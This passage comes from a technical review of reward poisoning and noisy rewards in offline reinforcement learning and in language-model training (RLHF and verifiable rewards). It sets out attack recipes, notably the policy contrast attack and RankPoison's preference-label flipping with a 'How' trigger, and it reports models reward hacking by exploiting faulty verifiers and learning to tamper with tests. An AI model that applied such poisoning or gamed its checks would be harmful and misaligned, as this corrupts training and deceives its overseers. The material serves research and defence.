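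On medium data from Hopper, ATAC did better with each kind of wrong reward than with the true one. When trained on negated rewards, which penalize staying upright and moving forward, the robot still stayed up for an average of 998 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 808 under the true rewards.

### Why the recorded actions can outweigh the rewards

An offline learner cannot check its estimates for actions that nobody recorded. If its network rates such an action far too highly, the learner will adopt the action and never discover the mistake. Most offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, which means that they assign low values to unrecorded actions or penalize policies that depart from the recorded behaviour. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

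maximize the return on the recorded rewards

subject to never reaching a state and action outside the data

They call this tendency a survival instinct. It differs from copying the recorded actions, because a pessimistic learner avoids even a recorded action if it can lead to a state where the records stop.

The rest of the explanation is in the data. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy can stay within the data for 1,000 steps only by keeping the robot upright. In the data, robots that stayed upright were mostly moving forward. Training on false rewards can therefore select only among policies that keep the robot upright, and most of those are good.

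The pessimism must be strong enough to outweigh the false rewards. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every recorded step has a false reward of −1. Staying within the data forever is then worth −100. If the learner values leaving the data at −50, leaving looks better, but at −200 it looks worse. Li and colleagues allowed ATAC's estimates to fall to twice the lowest return possible under the rewards, which is −200 in this example.

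They describe offline learning as doubly robust because it can succeed if either the rewards are right or the data favour good behaviour. Expert data are the simplest case of the second condition. If an optimal policy produced all the records, staying within them means acting optimally, whatever the rewards. This probably explains why all five algorithms reached expert level on Walker's expert data with every kind of wrong reward.

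In Meta-World, Li and colleagues marked the goal as a final state, where an agent can in effect remain forever, while failed attempts stopped after 500 steps. Only successful attempts therefore offered a way to stay within the data indefinitely. On a target-reaching task, ATAC succeeded 86% of the time with the true rewards and at least 81% with each kind of wrong reward, compared with 59% for an imitator. The result depends on this marking. Li and colleagues note that the original environment gives every attempt the same length, so its data would not generally favour success in this way.

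### Where the effect disappears

All half-cheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data does not favour good episodes over bad ones. On the medium-expert data, ATAC's score roughly halved when it was trained on wrong rewards, and fell below the average score of the recorded episodes.

Varied data also weaken the effect, although they usually help an offline learner. The medium-replay data come from many versions of a policy and contain several ways to keep a robot upright, some much better than others. The learner needs accurate rewards to tell which are better. Suppose the data record only two actions, worth 1 and 0.9. A learner that keeps to recorded actions earns at least 0.9 whatever the attacker does to the rewards. If the data also include an action worth 0.1, false rewards can lead the learner to choose it.

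For each dataset and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for the strength of the pessimism and kept the one with the best true score. The victim of an attack might have only the false rewards, and so could not choose the setting this way.

They also removed the records of falls from the Hopper and Walker data before training with wrong rewards, because the learner could otherwise have stayed within the data by falling. An attacker who changes only rewards would leave those records in place.

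Removing the falls also makes some of the failures hard to interpret. CQL, another offline algorithm, scored 81.4 on Walker's medium data with the true rewards and 2.0 with zero rewards. Most of that drop came from the missing records, because CQL scored only 2.1 with the true rewards and the falls removed. Removing the falls hardly changed ATAC's score on the same data.

The survival instinct can also be a drawback. Li and colleagues warn that if the recorded behaviour is biased or harmful, correcting the rewards may not change what the learner does.

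### An attack that works within the recorded behaviour

Random and negated rewards are crude attacks. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, designed a better one, the policy contrast attack, for an attacker who has the whole dataset but does not know the victim's algorithm. They assume only that the victim will find nearly the best policy that the data support. The attacker works as follows:

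1. It trains a policy on the data with every reward negated. This finds one of the worst policies within the recorded behaviour.
2. It trains a policy on the true rewards, gives a low reward to every record whose action is close to that policy's, and trains again. Five rounds produce five good policies.
3. It returns to the original data and raises the reward wherever the recorded action is close to the bad policy's. The increase is largest for an exact match and shrinks to zero at a set distance.
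4. It assigns a fixed low reward to records whose action is close to a good policy's, unless the action is also close to the bad policy's.

The attack relies on both promoting the bad policy and penalizing the good ones. With promotion alone, the learner could still settle on a good policy, and with penalties alone, the attacker could miss other policies that were just as good.

Xu and colleagues gave the attacker the budget needed to flip the signs of a random 30% of the rewards, and also ran that simpler attack for comparison. They tested three common offline algorithms, TD3+BC, IQL and CQL, and the attacker always used a different algorithm from its victim. The table shows the average score over five runs. The column for recorded behaviour comes from Li and colleagues.

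| Dataset and learner | Recorded behaviour | No attack | 30% of signs flipped | Policy contrast | All signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 64.4 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert, TD3+BC | 64.8 | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay, IQL | 27.2 | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker, medium, CQL | 62.0 | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
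| Walker, medium-replay, IQL | 14.8 | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay, CQL | 15.0 | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

On average, the policy contrast attack reduced the score by 32% and random sign flips reduced it by 15%. Two attacks that Xu and colleagues adapted from the online work of Xu, Zeng and Singh were each the strongest on one dataset. On the Hopper medium-expert data, the policy contrast attack was effective against all four algorithms they tried, though AWAC was much more resistant than the others.

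The attacker had a large budget, since flipping 30% of the signs changes the rewards by a total of 60% of their combined absolute size. The attacker could also change any single reward by up to twice the largest reward in the data, so some raised rewards could reach three times that size, which a range check would catch. The attack still worked when the limit per record was halved. Xu and colleagues did not test the attack against a filter.

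### Whether the two results conflict

Li and colleagues found that offline learners can ignore rewards that are completely wrong, whereas Xu and colleagues lowered learners' scores by changing only some of the rewards. Both groups also trained learners on fully negated rewards, and their experiments share four combinations of dataset and algorithm.

| Dataset and learner | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
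|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay, IQL | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| Walker, medium-replay, IQL | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, medium-replay, CQL | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Walker, medium, CQL | 14.5 | 67.7 |

Both groups found that negating the rewards seriously damaged performance on the three varied datasets. Their results on Walker's medium data differ widely. The missing falls are a likely reason, since removing falls from that dataset ruined CQL's performance even with the true rewards.

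The groups also used different algorithms on Hopper's medium-expert data and got very different results. With negated rewards, all five of Li and colleagues' algorithms scored between 89 and 95, while TD3+BC scored 17 in the other study. The records of falls may again be part of the reason. If those records stay in the data, falling ends the negative rewards and so can look like the best choice.

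The two results are therefore mostly compatible. Zero and random rewards do not favour any action, so pessimism determines what the learner does. The policy contrast attack promotes particular recorded actions, which pessimism about unrecorded actions does not prevent, though it does limit how bad the promoted policy can be. In all six of Xu and colleagues' main tests, the attacked learner still scored above the average of the recorded behaviour, and the largest losses were on medium-replay data, which includes a lot of bad behaviour. Xu and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI, the two algorithms that were most robust to wrong rewards in Li and colleagues' experiments.

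### False rewards compared with other false data

An attacker with access to a dataset can change the states and actions as well as the rewards. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted 30% of the records in medium-replay data, changing the state, the action, the reward or the next state. In their adversarial tests, they chose false states and actions to get the lowest possible value from a trained value network, while keeping each number within one standard deviation of its true value. For rewards, they only flipped the sign. The table shows average scores over Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah.

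| Corrupted part | Imitation | EDAC | CQL | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 23 | 12 | 48 | 34 | 52 |
| Action | 12 | 33 | 19 | 31 | 54 |
| Reward | 24 | 40 | 38 | 58 | 65 |
| Next state | 24 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 54 |

False next states did the most damage to standard offline algorithms. In the learning target, the discounted value of the next state is usually much larger than the reward. If each step earns a reward of about 1 and γ is 0.99, flipping the sign of a reward moves the target by about 2, while a false next state can move it by up to 99. Yang and colleagues found that false next states produced many extreme targets, whereas false rewards barely changed the spread of the targets.

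This comparison makes reward attacks look weaker than they are, because the sign flips were random and the other attacks were not. As in the earlier maze experiment, flipping 30% of the signs at random multiplies the average reward by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and leaves the best policy unchanged. With the same budget, Xu and colleagues' planned attack cut IQL's score on Walker's medium-replay data from 80.2 to 31.9, while random flips cut it only to 78.7. Yang and colleagues also tried doubling the flipped rewards, which lowers the multiplier to 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and IQL's score on Walker fell from 73.5 to 22.9.

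IQL's relative robustness seems to come from how it learns a policy. It imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(βA), where A is the action's estimated advantage over the average for that state. With β = 3, an action that looks 0.5 better than average has a weight of about 4.5, and one that looks 0.5 worse has a weight of about 0.2. False rewards can change these weights but cannot introduce an action that nobody recorded. Replacing this step with one that maximizes the Q-value reduced the score under mixed corruption almost to zero.

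Robust IQL adds three changes:

- It rescales the states so that no feature dominates because of its units.
- It replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. An error of 10 then pulls on the network no harder than an error of 1 if the threshold is 1.
- It trains several Q-networks and uses a low estimate from among them, such as the second lowest of five. Ordinary IQL uses the lower of two, which can drive the values steadily down when next states are false.

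These changes reduced the average loss caused by adversarial corruption from 46% to 22% of the clean score and added little computing time. However, Yang and colleagues tuned the new settings separately for each robot and each type of corruption, and an owner would not know which part of the data an attacker had changed.

They also prove a bound on IQL's loss from corruption that grows with the square root of the average corruption per record, but its constants make it very loose. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.99 and the best possible coverage, changing 30% of the rewards by 1 gives a bound of about 15,000 on a scale of 100. The bound falls below 100 only when the attacker changes fewer than about one reward in 80,000.

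### What an offline learner can guarantee

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied the contamination model from their online work to fixed datasets. The attacker sees all the records and may replace a fraction ε of them with anything. The learner assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. A table of S states and A actions is the special case d = SA.

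They prove that for every algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, the learner's loss is of order dHε, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The attacker only needs to change rewards. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs and the attacker controls 0.5% of the records. At least one pair accounts for no more than 1% of the data, so the attacker can falsify half of its records and shift its average reward by 0.5. If a competing pair's average reward appears to be 0.25 lower, the learner cannot tell whether that pair is really worse or the attack has reversed the order. Either choice could reduce the reward by 0.25 per step. Zhang and colleagues' best lower bound for online learning does not contain the factor d.

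If the data cover every direction in the space of features, the learner can come close to this limit without knowing ε. Its method repeatedly fits values with a regression designed to withstand false data. Apart from a term that vanishes as the dataset grows, its loss is at most of order

(σ + H)H²ε / ξ,

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and ξ measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction. ξ cannot exceed 1/d. With H = 10, σ = 1, d = 10 and the best possible coverage, the bound is 11 when the attacker controls one record in 1,000. The largest possible return is 10, so even this small attack makes the guarantee empty.

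Most real datasets have gaps, and then the learner has to know ε or an upper limit on it. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example that has one state and two actions. Suppose 1% of the records are for action A, with an average reward of 1, and the rest are for action B, with an average of 0.5. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

- Nobody has tampered with the data, and A is the better action.
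- A is really worth 0, and an attacker who controls 1% of the records has changed every one of its rewards to 1.

A learner that is sure to do well on clean data must choose A, so it earns 0 instead of 0.5 in the second case. More data will not help if the attacker's share stays at 1%. An online learner could try A a few hundred more times, and the attacker could falsify only a small share of those trials. If A made up half of the dataset, an attacker with 1% of the records could shift A's average reward by only 0.02.

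Ordinary pessimism does not solve this problem, because its penalty for rarely recorded actions shrinks as the number of records grows. In a dataset of a million records, action A has 10,000, which is normally plenty. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty that does not shrink as the dataset grows. It is of order H√(ε/ν), where ν is the action's share of the data. In the example, ν and ε are both 0.01 and H is 1, so the penalty is 1 and the learner chooses B. If the data are in fact clean, the learner has given up the better action. With this penalty, the learner's loss from corruption, relative to any policy that the data cover well, is of order √ε.

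*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies how many poisoned trajectories, or recorded episodes, a learner can tolerate under a given criterion. It allows the attacker to add or remove whole trajectories, a threat particularly relevant to pessimistic learners because the recorded actions limit what they will do. However, a limit on the number of trajectories gives little protection against an attacker who makes changes throughout the data. A certificate for 50 poisoned trajectories does not cover an attack that changes a few rewards in each of 1,000, and the policy contrast attack can change rewards wherever a recorded action resembles one of its policies.

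## Rewards for language models

A language model can also learn from rewards, but it usually receives one reward for a complete answer instead of one for every step. These rewards come mainly from people, who compare answers and choose the ones they prefer, or from a verifier (a program or another model) that checks whether an answer is correct.

### Who can alter the rewards

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model, which is a network that gives any answer a score R, learns from these choices. It assumes that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability

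1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))),

so a lead of 2 points means that about 88% of annotators would choose A. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. A false label reaches the language model only through the reward model, which may generalize from it to answers that nobody has rated.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verifier typically gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It may check a maths answer against a reference answer, run a program against a set of tests, or use another language model to judge the response.

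An annotator can falsify preference labels, and so can the company that supplies the annotators or anyone who can edit the stored dataset. Anyone who writes a verifier's reference answers or tests, maintains its software, or runs the model that acts as judge can corrupt the verifier.

Rewards can also be wrong without any tampering. Annotators make mistakes, and a verifier that compares text may reject 0.5 because the reference answer is 1/2. A model in training may also learn to exploit a flaw in the verifier, which is a form of reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes language-model judges that approved an answer consisting only of a colon. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with such a judge, 94% of the model's answers became the words "Thought Process:".

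An attacker could introduce the same faults on purpose and pick the most harmful ones. Experiments with accidental errors therefore help show what an attacker could achieve, but they don't show how often anyone has tried such an attack.

### Flipping preference labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, designed an attack called RankPoison that changes nothing except preference labels. Its goal is to make a model's answers longer, which raises costs because providers often charge by the token, a word or part of a word. The model should otherwise stay harmless, so that safety tests do not reveal the attack. The attacker works as follows:

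1. It finds the comparisons in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer.
2. It keeps those in which a reward model trained on honest labels gives the two answers similar scores. Flipping these labels should do little damage to what the reward model learns about safety.
3. From what remains, it flips the labels of the pairs that differ most in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The researchers tested the attack on LLaMA-7B, using harmlessness labels from a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons. They compared the attack with a simpler one that flipped the same number of labels, chosen at random from the pairs found in step 1.

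| Labels | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.1 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random from step 1 | 73.5 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 85.6 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison without step 2 | 116.1 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

A second model trained on clean labels would presumably give the longer answer about half the time, so 57.1% is a small effect and 73.1% is a substantial one. The attack made harmful answers about a third more common, so it was less stealthy than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write that it does not hurt safety. The simpler attack nearly doubled their frequency.

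In another version, the attacker flipped labels only for questions that contained the trigger word "How". The poisoned model gave longer answers than the clean one to 70% of test questions with the trigger and 54% of those without it. This version had larger side effects, with harmful answers to questions without the trigger rising from 8.5% to 14.3%. The method also worked for a different goal. When the attacker favoured answers with exclamation marks, 76% of the poisoned model's answers contained them, compared with 1.7% of the clean model's.

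As a defence, the researchers discarded the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fitted worst and trained again. This lowered the share of longer answers only from 73.1% to 65.3%, and the share of harmful answers rose further, to 12.0%. The weak result is unsurprising because step 2 selects pairs with similar scores, and a flipped label on such a pair is hard to distinguish from a genuine one.

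RankPoison needs access to the whole dataset to choose its targets. A single annotator sees only a small part of it, and so could not pick the best 5% to target. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an attacker inside a data supplier than about one dishonest worker. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

### Learning from partly false labels

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as outliers. They give every comparison its own correction δ, so that the probability of the recorded choice depends on

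R(winner) − R(loser) + δ.

An honest label has δ = 0, and a large positive δ accounts for an annotator choosing an answer with a much lower score. Training fits the scores and the corrections δ together and adds a penalty of λ|δ| for each correction, which keeps most of them at zero.

The correction limits how strongly any one label can influence the reward model. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the recorded winner scores 3 points below the loser. On a scale from 0 to 1, this comparison's influence on the scores is 0.95 in ordinary training and 0.2 with the correction.

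The accompanying theorem covers a finite list of prompts and answers. If s of the n labels are bad, the squared error in the learned rewards is at most of order

s/n + (number of prompt-answer pairs)/n.

The error therefore vanishes only if the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. If an attacker always controls 5% of the labels, s/n stays at 0.05 and the error persists however much data the owner collects.

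The theorem also doesn't show that the corrections help, because it sets the penalty so high that every fitted correction is zero. The estimate is then the same as that of ordinary training under the same limits on the rewards, so the theorem shows that a small number of bad labels does limited harm even to an ordinary reward model. The evidence for the corrections comes from experiments.

In one set of experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on preference comparisons and flipped the labels of the clearest ones, which resembles an attack more than random mistakes do. With about a quarter of the labels flipped, ordinary training reached 8 to 21% of the return that the true rewards produced. The method's corrections raised this to 16 to 26%, so the robots still performed badly. With milder corruption, the method usually gave a modest improvement.

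They also applied the method to two public datasets without adding any errors. The method flagged 1.2% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a summarization dataset, and judges agreed with the flagged labels less often than with the rest. In the dialogue task, the trained model's answers beat the original model's 64% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with the ordinary method. The improvement probably comes from handling honest mistakes in the data.

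*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) proves guarantees that hold even if an attacker who controls a fixed fraction ε of the comparisons changes the recorded behaviour as well as the labels. The basic method sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons that fit worst, fits the reward model to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then passes the learned rewards to a robust offline algorithm, such as the one by Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

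How the loss grows with ε depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviours. The table leaves out all other factors.

| Assumption about the data | Growth of the loss | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers every direction in the feature space | About ε | 0.01 |
| Covers the best policy in a strong sense | √ε | 0.1 |
| Covers the best policy in a weaker sense | ε^(1/4), for small ε | 0.32 |

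Even in the best case, the bound's other factors include the cube of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for a ten-step task. At ε = 0.01, the bound is already about 10, the maximum total of ten rewards between 0 and 1. Mandal and colleagues also assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, so their guarantees do not extend to a language model attacked with RankPoison.

### How random verifier errors affect learning

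Most theory about verifiers concerns group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient algorithm in which the model writes several answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so answers with above-average rewards become more likely.

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability b, the false-negative rate. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

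J = 1 − a − b.

If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, correct answers earn 0.8 on average, wrong ones earn 0.1, and J is 0.7. When half the answers in a group are correct, the average reward is 0.45. Subtracting that average from each reward leaves, on average, 0.35 for a correct answer and −0.35 for a wrong one. A perfect verifier would leave 0.5 and −0.5, so the errors multiply the learning signal by 0.7.

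The same calculation works for any share c of correct answers. The group average is a + Jc, and subtracting it leaves an average of J(1 − c) for correct answers and −Jc for wrong ones. If the result is also divided by the standard deviation, the loss of signal depends on c. With the same error rates, the signal has about 70% of its error-free strength when half the answers are correct, but only 56% when a tenth are.

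Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict the course of training. In their simplest model, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

−ηJp²(1 − p)² / σ(p),

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Since every other factor is positive, the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong answers die out, as they would with a perfect verifier, only more slowly.
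- If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and accuracy has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If J is negative, the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones, and they take over.

Flipping each reward with probability q gives J = 1 − 2q, the factor by which random sign flips shrank the rewards in the maze experiment.

Rad and colleagues give a rule of thumb that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps (their formula for the ratio of speeds is inverted). Their equations imply a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect verifier, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of steps, so reducing it a hundredfold takes ten times as many steps. If the verifier has any false negatives, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t, and the same reduction takes a hundred times as many steps.

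Gupta and Joshi tested the prediction by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. However, J alone did not determine the final score, because training length was fixed and slower learning also produced a worse model. At J = 0.3, they report a final score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

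Real verifiers often have a J well above zero. On one set of maths problems, the review reports no false positives and 10.4% false negatives for a rule-based checker, so J is about 0.90. A language model acting as verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, for a J of about 0.50. By this measure, a model should be able to learn from either. But J, like the correction by Wang, Liu and Li, assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses which answers to misjudge.

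### The dispute over noisy rewards

Several studies support the optimistic view. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, flipped the rewards for 40% of maths questions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs. They flipped the test results for every answer in a group with a set probability (the noise rate). An 8-billion-parameter model lost an average of less than 1 percentage point at noise rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%. The evidence is weaker than the title's claim, because the loss at 20% could be as high as 2.9 points within the margin of error, and the validation set had only 90 problems.

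Flipping results for a whole group of answers at once made the noise easier to tolerate than flipping them individually. If all eight answers in a group are correct, flipping the whole group gives every answer the same reward, and the model learns nothing from it. Flipping the result for just one answer makes it look much worse than the other seven, which are no better. When Plesner and colleagues flipped results for individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Using a small language model as the verifier did much more damage, with a best score of 0.704.

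Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the view that models can learn well from wrong reference answers. Shao and colleagues had trained a model on maths problems whose reference answers were all supposed to be wrong, and it performed within 5% of a model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognize the correct answer in a different form.

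They then cleaned the whole dataset. One language model listed the valid answers to each problem, a program and a second language model looked for matches, and the researchers checked samples by hand. This removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers and left 12,769 problems. A model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8 to 10 percentage points lower on three groups of maths tests than one trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

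The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong reference answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With 50% wrong answers, five improved algorithms all remained at least 3 points behind ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. One of them corrects for known error rates, and it fell short even though the researchers gave it the true rates.

### Whether the type of error explains the disagreement

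Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results are compatible because they concern different errors. Lv and colleagues flipped rewards at random, as did Plesner and colleagues. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's dataset came from the model's own mistakes, so it could produce them easily, and it earned more than twice as much reward for them as for correct ones. The wrong answers also stayed the same each time the model returned to a question, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time.

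The best test of this explanation changes only the type of error and keeps the task, model and algorithm fixed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They began with a perfect verifier and added one fault at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training. Before training, the two models scored 20.6% and 16.2%.

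| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
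| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors did fairly little harm, although one of them lowered OLMo's score by more than 13 points. The models also learned to avoid the formatting mark. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo repeated English words in a way that the language detector misclassified. Both went on to learn arithmetic.

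Faults were much more harmful when they caused wrong answers with a recognizable feature, such as a trigger word, to be accepted. At the start, an ordinary answer was correct about a fifth of the time and so earned about 0.2 on average, while an answer with the trigger word always earned 1. Training therefore made the trigger word more common. Once every answer contained it, they all earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing more from it.

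The two words had different effects because they accompanied different ways of answering. A model that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, but one that used "python" wrote what looked like a program and then made up the program's output. In the "python" case, training therefore replaced a method that often worked with one that almost never did.

J could not have predicted this collapse. The faulty verifier still accepted every correct answer, so its false-negative rate was zero and J could not fall below zero. The theory therefore allows for learning or stagnation, but not a decline from 20.6% to 0.6%. Testing the verifier before training would not have given much warning either, because the model rarely triggered the fault at first.

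Egashira and colleagues tried about 60 three-word phrases to find out which triggers are dangerous. The outcome depended mostly on how often the untrained model used the phrase and whether its answers with the phrase were more or less accurate than the others. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers, mostly poor ones, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%. "Let me verify" was also associated with poor answers but appeared in only 5.9% of answers, and the model stopped using it and reached 89% accuracy. "To the result" was common but associated with good answers, and accuracy levelled off at 68%.

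An attacker who can add one rule to a verifier would therefore reward a habit the model already has that tends to produce wrong answers. Which habit works depends on the model. A version of Qwen trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" on this task, so a rule rewarding that word had no effect on it.

The rule also has to work reliably. When the verifier accepted "python" only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models ignored the trigger, probably because a model that gets most of its sums right earns more reward by solving them than by using a trigger that fails half the time.

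### What the type of error does not explain

The effect of false rewards depends on the model as well as the error. Gupta and Joshi cite a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whose performance collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of its rewards. J was 0.4 in that test, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) link such differences to what a model learned before reinforcement learning began. Llama models on maths and Qwen models on graph puzzles got worse once at least half of the labels were false. In both cases, the models' earlier training had included relatively little material of that kind.

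Llama's rewards during training were similar whether the labels were true or false, which suggests that it was memorizing them. After Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on more maths text and then on worked examples of reasoning, it learned successfully from noisy rewards. A finding that "training tolerates 40% noise" may therefore hold for one model but not another of similar size.

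Some apparent tolerance of incorrect rewards may not come from the rewards themselves. According to the review, completely random rewards raised a maths-trained Qwen model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but did little for other model families. The Qwen model could complete the text of more than half the problems when given the first 60% of each, so the test was probably in its training data. Researchers still disagree about whether this explains the gain.

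The review covers 46 studies that trained a model, and 44 of them used a Qwen model, so its evidence base is narrow. It also took its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so its agreement with them is not fully independent. Even so, their controlled experiment is strong evidence that two verifiers with similar error rates can have very different effects.

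### Protecting a verifier

Occasional access to a perfect verifier helps against some faults. Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, which largely restored learning with the milder faults, including "Certainly". With "python", accuracy still collapsed unless they used the perfect verifier on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the trigger, but it learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. In practice, an owner with a perfect, affordable verifier would use it on every step.

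Owners can also train a judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li, Wu and Liu in which this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42. But a new search found phrases that the improved judge accepted 9 to 31% of the time, and an attacker can repeat such a search after every improvement.

Checking the verifier alone may not be enough. Khalifa and colleagues, also cited in the review, first trained six models on example solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated by tampering with the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. They did not study this as an attack, but the result suggests that someone who supplied the examples could teach a model to exploit a flaw without touching its rewards.

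### Evidence from systems in use

The clearest evidence from outside controlled experiments concerns accidental errors. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 (62%). Correcting these raised the accuracy of five models by 6 to 12 percentage points. The models had between 32 and 685 billion parameters, so the problem affects large models too. In an audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, incorrect patches passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection of programming problems.

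Neither example involves sabotage. Wang and colleagues, Egashira and colleagues, and Zhu and Kang all corrupted the rewards in their own training runs, and none documents an outsider altering the rewards of a deployed language model. Gupta and Joshi do not describe such a case either, but their review mainly covers verifier errors and how models exploit them, rather than security incidents.

A real attack on preference labels could also be hard to recognize. The method by Bukharin and colleagues can flag a suspicious label, but it can't determine whether the annotator was careless, held an unusual opinion or meant to do harm. An owner would need other evidence, such as a record of who supplied each label and whether one person's errors all favoured the same kind of answer.
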